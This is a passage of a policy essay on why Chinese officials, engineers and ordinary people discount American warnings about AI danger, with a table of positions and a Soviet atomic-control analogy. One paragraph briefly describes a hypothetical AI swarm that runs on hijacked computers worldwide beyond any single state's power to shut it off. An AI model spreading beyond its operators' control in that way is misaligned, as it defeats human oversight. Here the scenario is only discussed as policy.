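Lavender Au, a writer from London who has lived in Beijing for eight years, describes conversations with unnamed friends and acquaintances in a late 2026 Guardian essay, which Actualno translated into Bulgarian. They treat AI "a little like the weather", as something to complain about and adapt to. They ask whether it is useful, whether they can make money from it and whether it will hurt their livelihoods. They all have a backup plan in case AI takes their jobs. Au knows data analysts and software engineers who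 are waiting to be laid off and wonder whether they have done enough to improve their AI skills.

The most ominous warnings Au came across were advertisements in which people selling cheap AI courses told customers that ordinary people had only two years to catch up. This echoes Xiang Biao's "last bus" and suggests that fear about AI sells well in China when it is about falling behind.

Au's account supports the idea that people have more immediate worries than extinction. But it rests on a handful of people Au knows, several of whom have jobs that AI threatens. Friends who don't bring up extinction may never have thought about it, think it impossible, or find it too remote to discuss over dinner.

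### Four reasons to reject a warning

These accounts give four reasons for not accepting the American warnings. Lily Kuo's New York Times report adds some researchers' views, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval summarizes in *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*. In the table, a dash means a person or text takes no clear position.

| Source of the view | Doubts the danger | Distrusts the Americans | Trusts the state to cope | Worries more about other harms |
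|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | – | Yes | – | – |
| Global Times commentary | No | Yes | – | – |
| Chen Yixin | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Liu Shengyu | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Comments on Liu's post | Some | Yes | – | – |
| Tsinghua researcher (Times) | Partly | – | – | – |
| Student (CNN) | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Au's acquaintances | – | – | – | Yes |

Distrust of the Americans appears in every row from the state, its newspapers and the technology industry, but in neither account of ordinary people. Officials and engineers compete with American companies and follow what Washington does, while Au's friends are thinking about their jobs.

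Outright disbelief is less common than the headlines suggest. The Tsinghua researcher Jie Cai told the Times that people in the industry often ignore such discussions because they think AI is still at a very early stage. Their doubt is about timing, and a few more incidents like the Hugging Face attack could remove it. The analyst Poe Zhao told CNN that Chinese warnings are quieter and concern misuse, social disruption and a loss of "operational control" rather than extinction.

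In Kuo's report, a safety specialist at Concordia AI also gives a cultural reason, saying that Chinese tradition emphasizes the unity of heaven and humanity, so people see technology as a companion rather than a force of destruction. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi know the same tradition but are still afraid.

There is more evidence of distrust toward the people issuing the warnings. Many people in Chinese technology circles call the warnings "fear marketing", according to Kuo. Liza Lin reports in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (2026) that Chinese developers dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy. Zhang thinks that analysts in Beijing look for American motives in balance sheets and polls, and so miss how sincerely Americans hold their convictions. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he believes in democracy, and the man was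 baffled that there was no other motive.

Amodei has drawn suspicion in the United States too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the American critic Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf still agrees that the race is dangerous, but doesn't want the companies to regulate themselves.

Beijing's treatment of Chinese people who give similar warnings is the best evidence that it matters who gives them. After Yao's warning in 2024, the government went on to support the safety association he helped to found. But Yao did not propose keeping China behind the United States, so the difference in treatment could reflect either distrust of Americans or dislike of their plan.

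There is less evidence for confidence in the state, and some of it concerns officials rather than the public. One woman told Kuo that the authorities can instantly cut off a whole city's electricity and take away people's phones, and asked how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer was a threat. Her argument works only for AI that stays within the Party's reach. The swarm Amodei imagines would run on hijacked computers around the world, so cutting the power in a Chinese city would not shut down the computers it used elsewhere.

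People can believe the warnings and still have other priorities. Someone who expects to lose her job next year may worry about that first even if she thinks AI could kill everyone in ten years.

### Accepting the danger but not the remedy

One reply to the view that China is unreceptive to AI safety is that people who accept the danger but reject the American remedy are already receptive. They find the concern plausible, and rejecting Amodei's plan isn't the same as refusing to slow down, because the plan also asks China to accept a lasting disadvantage. Similarly, the Soviet Union's rejection of an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 did not show that Stalin thought atomic bombs were harmless. The Soviets objected partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

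Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute questioned how cooperation on safety would work if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" she said to the Associated Press.

This reply is largely right about the Global Times commentary. It fits the Foreign Ministry less well, because Guo neither accepted nor denied the danger, and it fits Liu only if fear of powerful companies counts as an AI safety concern. The reply is also weak because conceding a danger in one sentence doesn't commit a government to anything. A government that objects to every remedy will do as little as one that sees no danger. The Soviet case ended in an arms race even though both sides understood the bomb.

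A fairer test is how people respond to the parts of the plan that don't put China at a disadvantage. Chinese companies could let outside evaluators in without US government permission and without giving up any chips. This would be a considerable change for companies that had published safety results for fewer than 4 percent of their models. The Global Times commentary did not address that proposal. Researchers could test public opinion in a similar way with a survey that describes the same slowdown to everyone but randomly varies whether an American company or a Chinese scientist proposed it, and whether it binds both countries equally.

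The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Donald Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". He and Xi met in Washington later that month. According to *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, a Common Dreams opinion piece critical of both American politicians and AI companies, they talked mainly about trade and resources and agreed on little of substance about AI.

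In November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. American laws that held back American companies would be harder to dismiss as marketing than an essay. Such laws should change some Chinese engineers' minds if they distrust the people giving the warnings, but will make little difference if they don't believe in the danger. In that case, many may just be pleased to see a competitor slow down.
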